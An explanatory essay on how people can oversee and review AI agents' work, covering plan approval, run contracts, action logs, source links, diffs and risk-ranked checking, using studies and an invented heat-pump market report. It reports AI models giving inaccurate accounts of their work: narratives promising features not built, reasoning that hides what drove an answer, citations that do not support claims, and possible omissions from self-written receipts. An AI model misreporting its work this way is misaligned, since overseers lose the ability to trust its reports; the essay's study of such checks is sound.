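The agent first checks the request for missing information and asks the user for it. It then restates the goal and lists its steps, its assumptions and the limits it will keep to. The user corrects whatever is wrong, the agent revises the plan, and work starts once the user approves.

Nielsen wants slow AI systems to ask their questions at the start instead of guessing. He describes the best clarifying question as "the smallest intervention that prevents the largest mistake". For the heat-pump report, that question would be "Who are the customers?"

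The user experience researcher Victor Yocco calls this kind of display an "intent preview" in *Designing For Agentic AI*. He considers it essential before an agent spends money, shares information with other people or does anything the user can't easily undo. In his example, an airline cancels a flight and the traveller's agent proposes to book a later one, tell the hotel and e-mail the new itinerary to her and her assistant. She can approve the plan, edit it or handle the problem herself. The third choice is useful when explaining the right plan would take longer than doing the job.

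For jobs lasting from ten minutes to several days, Nielsen suggests a "run contract", which states the expected time, a cost cap, what counts as done and what the agent will not do. The table combines a preview and a run contract for the heat-pump report, using invented entries.

| Part of the plan | What the agent writes | The director's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help the board decide whether to open an office in Warsaw | Correct |
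| Assumption | The customers own private homes | Wrong, because they run factories |
| Steps | Collect sales since 2020, compare the five largest suppliers, forecast sales to 2031, write a recommendation | Nothing about subsidies, if she thinks of them |
| Time and cost | 10 to 15 minutes, at most $20 | Fine |
| Done when | Every figure has a source and the report makes a recommendation | Fine |
| Will not do | Pay for data | She adds that it may not contact outsiders |

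The plan gives her a good chance of catching the misread brief, and some chance of noticing the missing subsidy. She can't yet find a wrong sales figure or a contradiction between chapters, because the agent hasn't written the report, so she still has to review it afterwards. Her ban on contacting outsiders works only if the agent obeys it or the software enforces it.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) mention in *Magentic-UI* that OpenAI's Deep Research asks clarifying questions and that GitHub Copilot Workspace, a coding tool, let programmers edit its plan directly. Their own open-source prototype from Microsoft Research, also called Magentic-UI, does both. It writes the plan as a list of steps in ordinary sentences. The user can rewrite a step or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts once she presses "Accept Plan". A plan written as a computer program could be more flexible,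 but most users would find it harder to read.

Editing a plan lets users add knowledge that a clarifying question might never bring out. Mozannar and colleagues imagine someone who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is unambiguous and the agent reasonably plans to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. When the researchers watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, participants often edited plans before the run, usually to add preferences of this kind.

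### How often a plan has to catch something

If the director discovers the misread brief only after reading and checking the whole report, she has wasted the 350 minutes that those take in the cost model. Suppose she needs 3 minutes to read the plan, enough for about 700 words at average speed. Reading it saves time on average if

chance that the plan exposes the error × 350 minutes > 3 minutes

Reading the plan therefore saves time on average only if her chance of catching a misread brief exceeds 3/350, or about 0.9%. If the agent misreads one brief in twenty and she notices half of those cases in the plan, the chance is 2.5%, and 3 minutes of reading saves her almost 9 minutes on average.

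The threshold rises if she would have noticed the mistake early in the report. If the first pages were plainly about private homes, she might stop after 5 minutes, and the plan would need a 60% chance of exposing the mistake. If she would notice only at the end of her 50 minutes of reading, the plan would need only a 6% chance. Plans therefore save the most time on misreadings that are hard to see in the finished work, such as a decision, mentioned only in a footnote, to leave out large heat pumps. If she would have missed the mistake and sent the report to the board, catching it in the plan could be worth far more than 350 minutes.

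The calculation leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for approval, which matters if the plan appears while the director is in a meeting. It also leaves out the chance that she spoils a sound plan by editing it. If a spoiled plan also wastes 350 minutes, her chance of catching an error has to exceed her chance of causing one by at least 0.9 percentage points for the review to save time.

### Whether people notice a bad plan

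In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people improve or spoil an agent's plans. They had 248 participants use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were sound. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions one by one, do both or do neither. The table gives the share of participants whose task ended with the correct result.

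| Task | Neither | Edit the plan | Correct the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the currency exchanges but introduced errors into some of the alarms. Across the six tasks, plans were slightly worse on average when people could edit them. The differences in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance. Taking part in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and lowered people's confidence in the plans.

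The currency plan failed every time in the two groups that couldn't edit it, yet 89% of one group and 80% of the other said they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. One participant in the study commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people, and the currency task supports this. The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence. The researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, but the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time on its own, so someone who trusted that plan to produce the right outcome was usually right.

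The flaw in the currency plan was also unusual. The user had asked for two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. Both exchanges were on the screen, so participants could see the problem only if they remembered that rule from the tutorial. The researchers rated all three flawed plans as covering what the user had asked for, so the study doesn't test whether people notice a misread brief. The director may do better at that, because she only has to compare the plan with what she wants.

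Product teams could easily mistake users' trust in plans for evidence that the plans are good. Yocco suggests aiming for users to accept more than 85% of plans without editing them. A team would reach this target if its plans were good, but also if users accepted them without reading them. He also suggests asking test participants to list a plan's steps ten seconds after it disappears. This can show whether they read the plan, but people can remember a bad step without recognizing that it is bad. Planting errors in the plans would be a better test.

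Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, ran such a test with 214 people. Participants received an AI-written plan and draft for tasks such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. In three of the five tasks, the plan contained a planted error, which might be a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones, and the draft followed the faulty plan. After judging whether the work was ready, participants did one of four things before judging it again:

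- chose a step and named an assumption behind it
- picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed
- answered both questions
- clicked "Proceed".

Naming an assumption reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a team that relied on their opinions could have chosen the weaker design.

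Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less success with an interface that listed the agent's assumptions, because people missed as many wrong answers as before. Perhaps people think harder when they have to name an assumption themselves than when they read one. The two studies used different tasks, though, and the test of the new interface was small.

Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study could already see the draft, so the study doesn't show how well the question would work before the agent starts work. That would be easy to try. The software might ask the director what the agent had assumed about her customers before she could approve her plan. To answer, she would have to look for the line about private homes.

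### When the agent departs from the plan

A user can approve a sound plan and still get bad work. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, the plan for the trip to Japan received the top rating, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all tasks, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. Nearly half of these failures came from wrong details in an action, and nearly half from actions the system could not carry out. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so current agents probably fail less often at such simple tasks.

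Participants also couldn't change the plan once the run had started, so anyone who noticed that the agent had skipped an exchange couldn't add the missing step.

In Magentic-UI, the lead agent checks its progress after each action and decides whether it needs a new plan. If it does, it returns to planning and asks the user to approve the revision. The user can also pause the run and change the remaining steps.

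Mozannar and colleagues tested the effect of human help by having a second AI model play the user. They gave this simulated user a human-written solution plan for each of 162 questions, most of which required web browsing, calculation or reading files. The system answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user's help.

That result is weak evidence that planning or re-approval helps. The simulated user commented on the plan, but it also helped when the agent got stuck. In 18% of tasks, the agent had no final answer and the simulated user supplied it. In a few other tasks, the simulated user revealed the answer by accident. These answers could in principle account for the whole gain. A fairer test would limit the simulated user to approving plans.

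The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI had mixed experiences with changing plans. Some appreciated that the agent adapted when it ran into errors, but three said it had ignored their edits. One of those three and two others found it excessive to have to approve a new plan when they had just asked for the change themselves.

An agent could avoid some of these interruptions by asking only about changes that matter. *Plan approval* then depends on what counts as a serious change. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses this with two kinds of review. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for unresolved choices with serious consequences and asks the user about them before it starts any work that depends on them. Before reporting its results, it reviews any tool failures and significant changes to the plan. It can then continue, correct the work, ask the user or present its conclusion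 with reservations.

Suppose the agent can't open the official table of Polish sales and uses a trade association's estimate instead. If it treats the substitution as a material change, the director learns about it before she relies on the figure. But the agent decides what is material, and it may misjudge that for the same reason it chose a poor substitute. For example, an agent that sees little difference between private homes and factories would have no reason to ask about switching from one to the other.

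### Work that cannot be planned in advance

Some work changes direction because of what people learn along the way. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system's five weeks of work on a mathematical problem open since 1953.

The problem is to choose a plus or minus sign for each row and column of a table of numbers so that, when every number is multiplied by the signs of its row and column, the total is as large as possible. This is very hard for big tables. Replacing each sign with an arrow of length one makes the problem easier, but the largest total may then come out too high. The Grothendieck constant is the smallest factor that limits this overshoot for every table. When the run began, mathematicians knew only that the constant was between about 1.677 and 1.782.

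One AI model did the mathematics and another wrote and ran programs. The researchers read reports on the sessions and left instructions in a shared file, so they could steer the work without stopping it. They gave about 40 instructions over roughly 240 sessions. The reasoning model cost about $5,400.

Three of these instructions led to the main result. The system first tried to lower the upper limit. In sessions 12 to 17, six different approaches failed for the same reason, and the system started on a seventh. The researchers told it to stop and instead try to prove that no approach of this kind could do much better. By a known theorem, such a proof would raise the lower limit.

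The system then proved a version for two dimensions, but it needed one that held in any number of dimensions. Fourteen later sessions each solved a small part of this problem and recorded it as progress, but none produced the general proof. The researchers told the system to spend several sessions on theory alone, and it soon found a formulation that worked. It was then inclined to pursue the strongest possible result, so they told it to finish a weaker one first. About a day after finding the formulation, it had a complete written proof that the constant is at least 6π/11, or about 1.714. The researchers later verified the proof themselves.

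Nielsen concludes from the study that long projects need checkpoints where a person decides whether to "continue, reframe, or abandon" the work. A single approval at the start would not have been enough here. A plan could have included the route to the lower limit, since the researchers' original problem statement had already suggested it, but nobody could have known in advance that the other approach would fail six times for the same reason.

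The second intervention suggests that a person at a checkpoint should ask whether the work is getting closer to its goal. Each of the fourteen sessions had proved something, so a list of recent results would have looked like good progress. The researchers had to ask whether those results were bringing the general proof any closer.

A checkpoint's usefulness also depends on what the person reads. The system kept a short summary of the project and rewrote it about 200 times, losing important warnings. In session 4, it built a quick calculation tool and noted that the scores were safe only for exploration. The note later disappeared from the summary, and by session 44 one of those scores had become the project's record for the upper limit. A later test found no support for it, and the record had to be removed. The warning was still in the archive, so a person deciding at a checkpoint needs access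 to the archive as well as the summary.

Li and colleagues describe a single run, with no comparison run without human intervention. The system might eventually have changed direction by itself, and it is unclear how many of the other instructions helped. They count the instructions but not the hours people spent reading reports, so the study can't show whether the checkpoints saved review time overall.

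The researchers also had the expertise to see that six different failures had a common cause. If an agent spent a week looking for Polish factory sales and found only figures for private homes, the director might not know whether better data existed. She could still set a limit in the run contract, such as two days without a usable source, after which the agent would have to stop and ask her whether to continue.

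## Recording what the agent did and where its claims came from

While editing the plan, the director told the agent not to contact outsiders. She can't tell from the finished report whether it complied, so she needs an action trail, an ordered record of what the agent did and which files, sources and systems it touched. To check a sales figure, she needs its provenance, the link from the figure to its source.

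### A log, a narrative and a link

Three kinds of record can appear on the same screen and look much alike. The software that carries out the agent's actions can keep a log of every page the agent opens, file it changes or message it sends. The model can write a narrative of what it did and why. A claim in the report can link to its source. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Log | Narrative | Source link |
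|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "10:04, message sent to a distributor in Kraków" | "I compared prices from five suppliers" | A link from the 2025 sales figure to a row in an official table |
| Where it comes from | The software around the model | The model | Usually the model, though software can attach the link when the agent copies a figure |
| What it can prove | That an action took place, or that none did | Only that the model wrote those words | That the source contains the figure |
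| What it leaves open | Why the agent acted, and whether it read a page correctly | Whether the account is true | Whether the source is right |

A log can prove this only if every action passes through the software that keeps it and the agent can't edit the entries. If the agent sent an e-mail from a web page and the software recorded only that it had opened the page, the log would miss the message. With a complete log, the director can filter for outgoing messages and answer her question in seconds. If the list is empty, the agent sent none. The model's own narrative can't prove that, because the model may have left an e-mail out.

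Designers can easily make an agent's account of its work look like a log of what it did. For example, the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface came from the agent's reasoning.

A genuine log may also be edited before the user sees it. Yocco's *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)* describes a "View Logs" button that expands a friendly status message into the system's technical record. He insists that companies clean up this record before displaying it, since it can expose security tokens or trade secrets. That is sensible for everyday use, but someone investigating a serious incident would need the unedited log.

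### Interim conclusions and receipts

For a ten-hour run, Nielsen suggests replacing the progress bar with "conceptual breadcrumbs", short summaries of what the agent has concluded so far. A bar at 40% doesn't show whether the work is going in the right direction. If the heat-pump agent reported after two minutes that most buyers were homeowners, the director could stop it there and avoid reviewing a report on the wrong market. People also forget what they asked for on longer runs, so Nielsen wants the system to remind them of the original request, the main decisions since then and the current state of the work. The system should interrupt them only when it can't continue without them, and send an ordinary e-mail about decisions that merely affect quality.

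Breadcrumbs are narrative, so they can't prove that the agent did the work behind them, but they can still reveal a wrong direction.

Nielsen wants users to get a receipt after the run, listing what the agent changed, which systems it touched, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. He doesn't specify where each entry should come from, so the last column of this made-up receipt gives one possible source for each.

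| Part of the receipt | Entry for the heat-pump report | Best source for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Created a report and a spreadsheet, and replaced last year's market summary | Log |
| Systems touched | Web browser, shared drive, e-mail | Log |
| Assumptions | Subsidies for buyers continue at their present level | Narrative, because a list of actions doesn't contain assumptions |
| What the user can undo | She can restore the old summary for 30 days, but can't recall the e-mail | Log, plus the rules of each system |

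The director would learn from the receipt that the agent used e-mail and what it assumed about subsidies, which she or a colleague might know to be wrong. She could not learn either from a close reading of the report. She could use the undo entry to decide what to deal with first, since she can restore a file next week but may want to telephone the distributor today. If the model wrote all four entries itself, though, it could leave the e-mail out of the receipt too.

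Yocco argues that every agent needs to keep a lasting record of its work because people don't watch it happen. He describes insurance underwriters who produce fifty quotes a day, clicking "Generate", switching to another task and coming back for the result. An underwriter who expects a premium of $500 to $600 accepts $550 at once. If the system returns $900, she wants to know why, but the note about a high-risk surcharge has disappeared with the progress display. She then works out the quote by hand, so the software saves her no time. A stored link to the calculation could have shown her the surcharge.

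His example also suggests that people won't open a record when the result doesn't surprise them. The underwriter investigates $900 because it surprises her, but she would accept $550 even if the system had reached it by mistake. The director doesn't know the Polish market and may have no figure in mind, so few numbers will surprise her.

### Why some explanations help and others do not

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort and reward of checking against those of accepting it. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. Many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because the explanations saved hardly any effort.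 In one, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the explanation was a list of ingredients that they would have had to estimate one by one.

Five studies tested the theory with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

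The highlighted route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. When people read the same route in words ("left, up, right"), they accepted wrong suggestions as often as with no route. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

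A link that opens a table at the right row resembles the highlighted route, while three paragraphs of reasoning about the figure are closer to the written directions. But the mazes were easier to check than a market report would be. Every wrong suggestion had a visible fault that anyone who traced the route would find, whereas an agent can misjudge the Polish market for reasons that look sound.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stricter claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld collected 29 experimental comparisons and checked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification, and typically just marked the words or factors that had influenced the AI most. None of the 24 showed a clear benefit from the explanation.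 In three of the 24, the team did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation allowed verification, and the team did better than either alone in all five.

This split is probably cleaner than it would be in new experiments, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. The maze experiments are also one of their five successes, so the two papers don't independently support the same idea.

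Their examples help in deciding what a link should contain. If an AI names the city where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it judges a film review to be positive and highlights the compliments, the reader still has to weigh them against the complaints. Fok and Weld also imagine asking an AI which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect that showing only the route to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the person needs to compare all three routes. Likewise, if the heat-pump report claims that Poland is Europe's fastest-growing market, the director needs a link to the other countries' figures as well as Poland's.

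Links can't verify some claims. For example, a link can show that a government agency published a forecast for 2031, but nobody can check whether the forecast was right until then.

### Explanations and sources from language models

The maze studies used a simulated AI, while *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested answers written with real language models. Its 308 participants answered two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were right and half were wrong, and each came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over the right and wrong answers.

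| What came with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

The explanation made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. With the links, people agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but they still did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues had made the test hard on purpose by choosing questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

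People opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases. Some who didn't may have treated the links as a sign of quality, since several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible. When a wrong answer came with links, average confidence in the final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although people still accepted 68% of those answers. Yocco sees an advantage in a receipt building trust even if nobody opens it. For a reviewer, that trust is a risk, because she may feel that she has checked something just because a receipt is available.

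AI-written reports usually contain both prose and links. When people saw an answer with both, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone. But some explanations revealed the error. In the Brazil example, the AI answered "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and people accepted those answers less often.

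The links also made people slower. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question with links and 0.89 minutes without them. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, since easier checking should lead some people to check answers they would otherwise have accepted. Whether links save time therefore depends on what the reviewer would have done without them.

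### What source links save

The director in the cost model checks all 150 claims whatever the interface, so links affect only her speed. Suppose a link that opens at the right passage cuts each check from 2 minutes to 40 seconds. Her checking time would fall from 300 minutes to 100, and the whole job from 430 to 230. She would then be 4.2 times as fast as the analyst who writes the report by hand, up from 2.2 times.

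This assumes that every link supports its claim, and recent measurements suggest that many don't. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports from 14 language models. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider's models did worst on whether the page supported the claim. When the models searched more deeply, accuracy fell, though the links still worked and stayed on topic. A reviewer who only checked that a few of the pages were about Polish heat pumps would miss the unsupported claims.

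*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects figures from other benchmarks. On a 2025 benchmark of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, an AI search service, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks score citations differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean citations got worse. Newer products may also do better than those tested in 2025.

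If a link fails, the director loses the 40 seconds and then has to find a source herself. Suppose that takes her the usual 2 minutes. At 94% accuracy, 9 of the 150 links fail and checking takes 118 minutes. At 78%, 33 fail and it takes 166 minutes. Both are well under the 300 minutes she needs without links. On these assumptions, links save time as long as fewer than two-thirds of them fail.

Two minutes may be too little for a claim that the agent couldn't support. If each of the 33 took ten minutes, checking would take 430 minutes in total. But the same claims would be just as hard to check in a report without links, so the links wouldn't be the cause of the delay. A failed link doesn't prove that the claim is wrong, because the agent may have attached the wrong page to a correct figure.

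Inaccurate citations do more harm when the reviewer doesn't open them. A director who took 150 links as proof of 150 claims might send the board 33 unsupported claims. In about 13 minutes, she could open 20 links chosen at random. If 33 of the 150 links don't support their claims, she has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them, and she would then know not to trust the rest. If only 9 are bad, the chance is about 73%.

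Software can prevent some of these failures by recording a figure's source when the agent copies it, instead of having the model add the citation afterwards. The link would then lead to the row the agent used, though that row could still be the wrong one or contain a trade association's guess.

### When the narrative does not match the work

A narrative has two ways of being false. It may misdescribe the finished product, or it may misdescribe how the model arrived at it.

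*Design Theater* (Imteyaz et al., 2026), the study of 120 AI-generated interfaces described earlier, measured the first kind of mismatch. Two evaluators gave a tool 1 point for each promise it kept, half a point for each it partly kept and nothing for the rest.

The finding that a quarter of the promises were not kept comes from the average score of 0.75. Because partly kept promises earned half a point, the share not fully kept could be anywhere from 25%, if all of those scored zero, to 50%, if all of them scored half a point. For interactive features, the score of 0.66 gives a range of 34% to 68%.

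The researchers also built two design principles into each request without naming them. For example, a booking page might need to let people correct a mistake. The last column shows how many of these principles the tools followed.

| Tool | Promises kept, all tasks | Promises kept, interactive tasks | Unstated principles followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.87 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Bolt | 0.84 | 0.73 | 60% |
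| ChatGPT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 73% |
| Vercel v0 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Firebase Studio | 0.53 | 0.43 | 29% |

Claude's explanations matched its interfaces best, but ChatGPT's interfaces came closest to what the requests called for, so an accurate account of the work doesn't guarantee that the work is right. On interactive tasks, ChatGPT followed six of the 16 principles, and the other four tools each followed at most one. A tool could also improve its score for kept promises by making fewer promises.

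Imteyaz and colleagues argue that the restriction to basic web code doesn't excuse the broken promises, because the restriction was part of the request and the promises came from the tools themselves. They measured how often such narratives are wrong but didn't test whether people notice the gaps, so the study doesn't show how often the narratives mislead anyone.

The other mismatch is harder to detect. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not be an accurate record of how they reached the answer. Turpin and others (2023), cited by Imteyaz and colleagues, added misleading cues to questions. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In other experiments, researchers altered early steps in a model's reasoning and the final answer stayed the same, which suggests the answer didn't depend on those steps.

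Suppose the director's request mentioned that the chairman is keen on Warsaw. The agent recommends going ahead and explains that it chose the higher of two forecasts because that one was more recent. She can confirm the dates, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the agent would have chosen the lower forecast if she hadn't mentioned the chairman's enthusiasm.

Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, a reviewer can use an explanation that lets her verify the answer, even if the model reached that answer some other way. People also justify conclusions after the fact, and others can still check their arguments. This holds for a sales figure, which is right or wrong however the agent found it. It holds less well for the choice of forecast, because two competent analysts could choose differently and the director may have to rely on the agent's judgement. It also fails when she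 wants to know what the agent will do next time. She would learn more about that by rerunning the request without the chairman than by reading the explanation more closely.

### Logs that are too long to read

Reading a complete log of a long run can take longer than checking the report. Suppose the log has 4,000 entries of 20 words each. At 238 words a minute, the director would need 336 minutes to read it, more than the 300 minutes she spends checking every claim without links.

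Even an agent's ordinary messages can be too much for users. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people think aloud while using two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The tasks were simple and the agents mostly succeeded, but the amount of communication overwhelmed users and was one of five main barriers to using the agents. Another was that the agents acted as if users trusted them before giving users reason to. A product team can't fix the lack of trust simply by showing users more of the work, because that would overwhelm them further.

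A short summary is quicker to read than the full record but can leave out what matters, as happened with the lost warning in the Grothendieck project. Yocco's compromise is a brief account on the screen and a button that opens the full record. He expects many people will never click it. If he is right, the brief account has to include anything that could change the decision, such as an e-mail to an outsider or a source the agent couldn't open.

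The full log is most useful to someone who already has a question. An engineer can search it for when a file changed, and the director can search it for "distributor". If she searched for "subsidy" and found nothing, she would have good reason to think the agent had never looked into subsidies. But she would run that search only if she already suspected the omission.

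## Views that show a reviewer where to look

Even with links that open at the right passage, the director needs 100 minutes to check all 150 claims. Nielsen suggests that the most successful companies in the era of AI agents may be those that make checking ten times faster. For the heat-pump report, that would mean 30 minutes instead of the original 300. The director would have 12 seconds per claim, which is hardly enough to open a source and find the figure. She would have to leave most claims unchecked, and the interface would need to help her choose which ones to check. Nielsen names risk-ranked lists of changes, maps of the model's confidence and spot checks as ways to do this, but he reports no tests of them.

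### Showing only what changed

Programmers rarely reread a whole program to approve an edit. Their software shows them a diff, which contains only the lines added, changed or removed since the old version. This saves time if the reviewer already trusts the old version.

When an AI tool writes from scratch, the reviewer has no earlier version to compare the result with. Hamel Husain, who advises companies on evaluating AI products, suggests on hamel.dev that designers supply one. A founder had asked him how to evaluate a tool that writes physical education lessons, and Husain proposed that the tool start from a lesson other teachers already use and mark what it changed. In his example, a teacher has a 45-minute class, 12 cones and 6 balls. The tool shortens the warm-up from ten minutes to eight and reduces the main activity from four stations and 8 balls to three stations and 6 balls. It gives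 a reason for each edit, and the teacher accepts or rejects the change.

The teacher still has to judge whether the original lesson suits her class, and the unmarked text can contain errors. The adapted lesson in the sketch calls for three station markers, which she did not list among her equipment, and neither marked edit mentions them. She could probably use cones instead, but she would discover the problem only by reading the rest of the lesson.

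Suppose the heat-pump agent had updated a report that the director checked last year, and only 40 of the 150 claims were new or different. A diff would mark those 40, and at 2 minutes each she could check them in 80 minutes instead of spending 300 on the whole report. But some of the old claims may be out of date. If last year's report correctly stated that buyers receive a subsidy, and the subsidy is now due to end next year, the diff won't mark the unchanged sentence. It would help to show beside each old claim when someone last checked it.

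If the agent reworded every paragraph, the diff would mark the whole report, so the reviewer should tell the agent to change a sentence only when the facts have changed.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose the director has an hour for checking, enough for 30 claims at 2 minutes each. If she picks them at random, she has about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 12 wrong claims. The calculation starts from the chance that all 12 are among the 120 claims she skips:

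1 − (120/150 × 119/149 × … × 109/139) ≈ 0.94

She would still miss nine or ten of them on average, as in the cost model. One wrong claim may matter far more than the others, such as the 2025 sales figure behind the forecast, and she has a 20% chance (30/150) of checking it.

A random sample is therefore better for judging the report as a whole than for finding a particular error. If 3 of the 30 claims she checks are wrong, she can estimate that about 10% of the report's claims are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 27%. That may be enough for her to send the report back.

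Sampling works best when there are many similar items and an error in any one of them can do only limited harm. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 invoices by type. If a clerk checks 300 at random and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong. She would need about the same number of checks for 100,000 invoices.

Sampling is a poor way to look for one fatal flaw in a contract. The clauses do different jobs, so finding 20 sound ones gives little reason to trust the next. A sample also can't include a clause that is missing from the contract.

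### Ranking by risk

The director would do better if the interface put the claims most in need of checking at the top. If a ranking placed 9 of the 12 wrong claims among the first 30, an hour of checking would find three-quarters of the errors. The totals in the table include the briefing, a full reading and 5 minutes to fix each error found.

| What the director checks | Wrong claims found | Escaped errors | Total minutes |
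|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 claims | 12 | 0 | 430 |
| 30 at random | 2.4 on average | 9.6 on average | 142 |
| The top 30 in the ranking | 9 | 3 | 175 |

Checking by the ranking takes her 33 minutes longer than checking a random sample because she finds more errors to fix. Compared with checking everything, it saves 255 minutes but misses three errors, which is 85 minutes saved per missed error. These figures assume that the ranking leads her to 9 of the 12 errors. If it were no better than chance, she would do no better than with the random sample.

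Risk depends on both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a date in the appendix has a 30% chance of being wrong and would take 5 minutes to fix later. The expected loss is 1.5 minutes, less than the 2 minutes needed to check the date. The 2025 sales figure has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but an error there would waste 40 hours, so the expected loss is 120 minutes. An interface that ranked claims only by how likely they were to be wrong would put the date first.

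Software can estimate part of the harm by tracing which figures feed into the forecast and the recommendation, but predicting where the model will be wrong is harder. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted the examples in two datasets by their existing labels and found sizeable groups on which a language model often failed. Automatic methods for finding such groups had mixed results. Teaching people the patterns helped them anticipate the model's errors, but the combined accuracy of person and model did not show the same benefit.

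A company could instead base the ranking on its own past corrections. If reviewers had found errors in 20% of currency conversions but only 1% of company names, the ranking could put conversions higher.

### Marking what the model is unsure of

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. An interface can use these probabilities to highlight the words the model was least likely to write. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers, who each corrected three short AI-written programs. They corrected one without highlights and another with the least probable tokens highlighted.

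In the third program, the highlights marked tokens that people were likely to edit. To predict these edits, the researchers had asked six other programmers to fix each program in advance, and they highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
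| Tests the corrected program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit. Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted, but the speed advantage over no highlights fell just short of statistical significance. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

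The likely-edit highlights were also close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already fixed the same programs. A tool that had to predict edits to new code would probably do worse.

### Why confidence does not track errors

Many of the improbable tokens came at points where the model had a free choice, such as the name of a new variable. In prose, similarly, a model might give "growing", "expanding" and "rising" a probability of 30% each because all three fit the sentence. It is then uncertain about the wording, even if the fact is well established. A false statement can also be highly probable. If the heat-pump report gives a wrong sales figure in its summary, the model may give that figure a probability close to 100% when repeating it in the fourth chapter, because it already appears in the text.

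*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) scores the uncertainty of short phrases that each carry one piece of information, with 1 being the most uncertain. In its example, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901," the phrase "Polish physicist" scores 0.08 and "1901" scores 0.81. The high score falls on the error, since Curie shared the physics prize in 1903.

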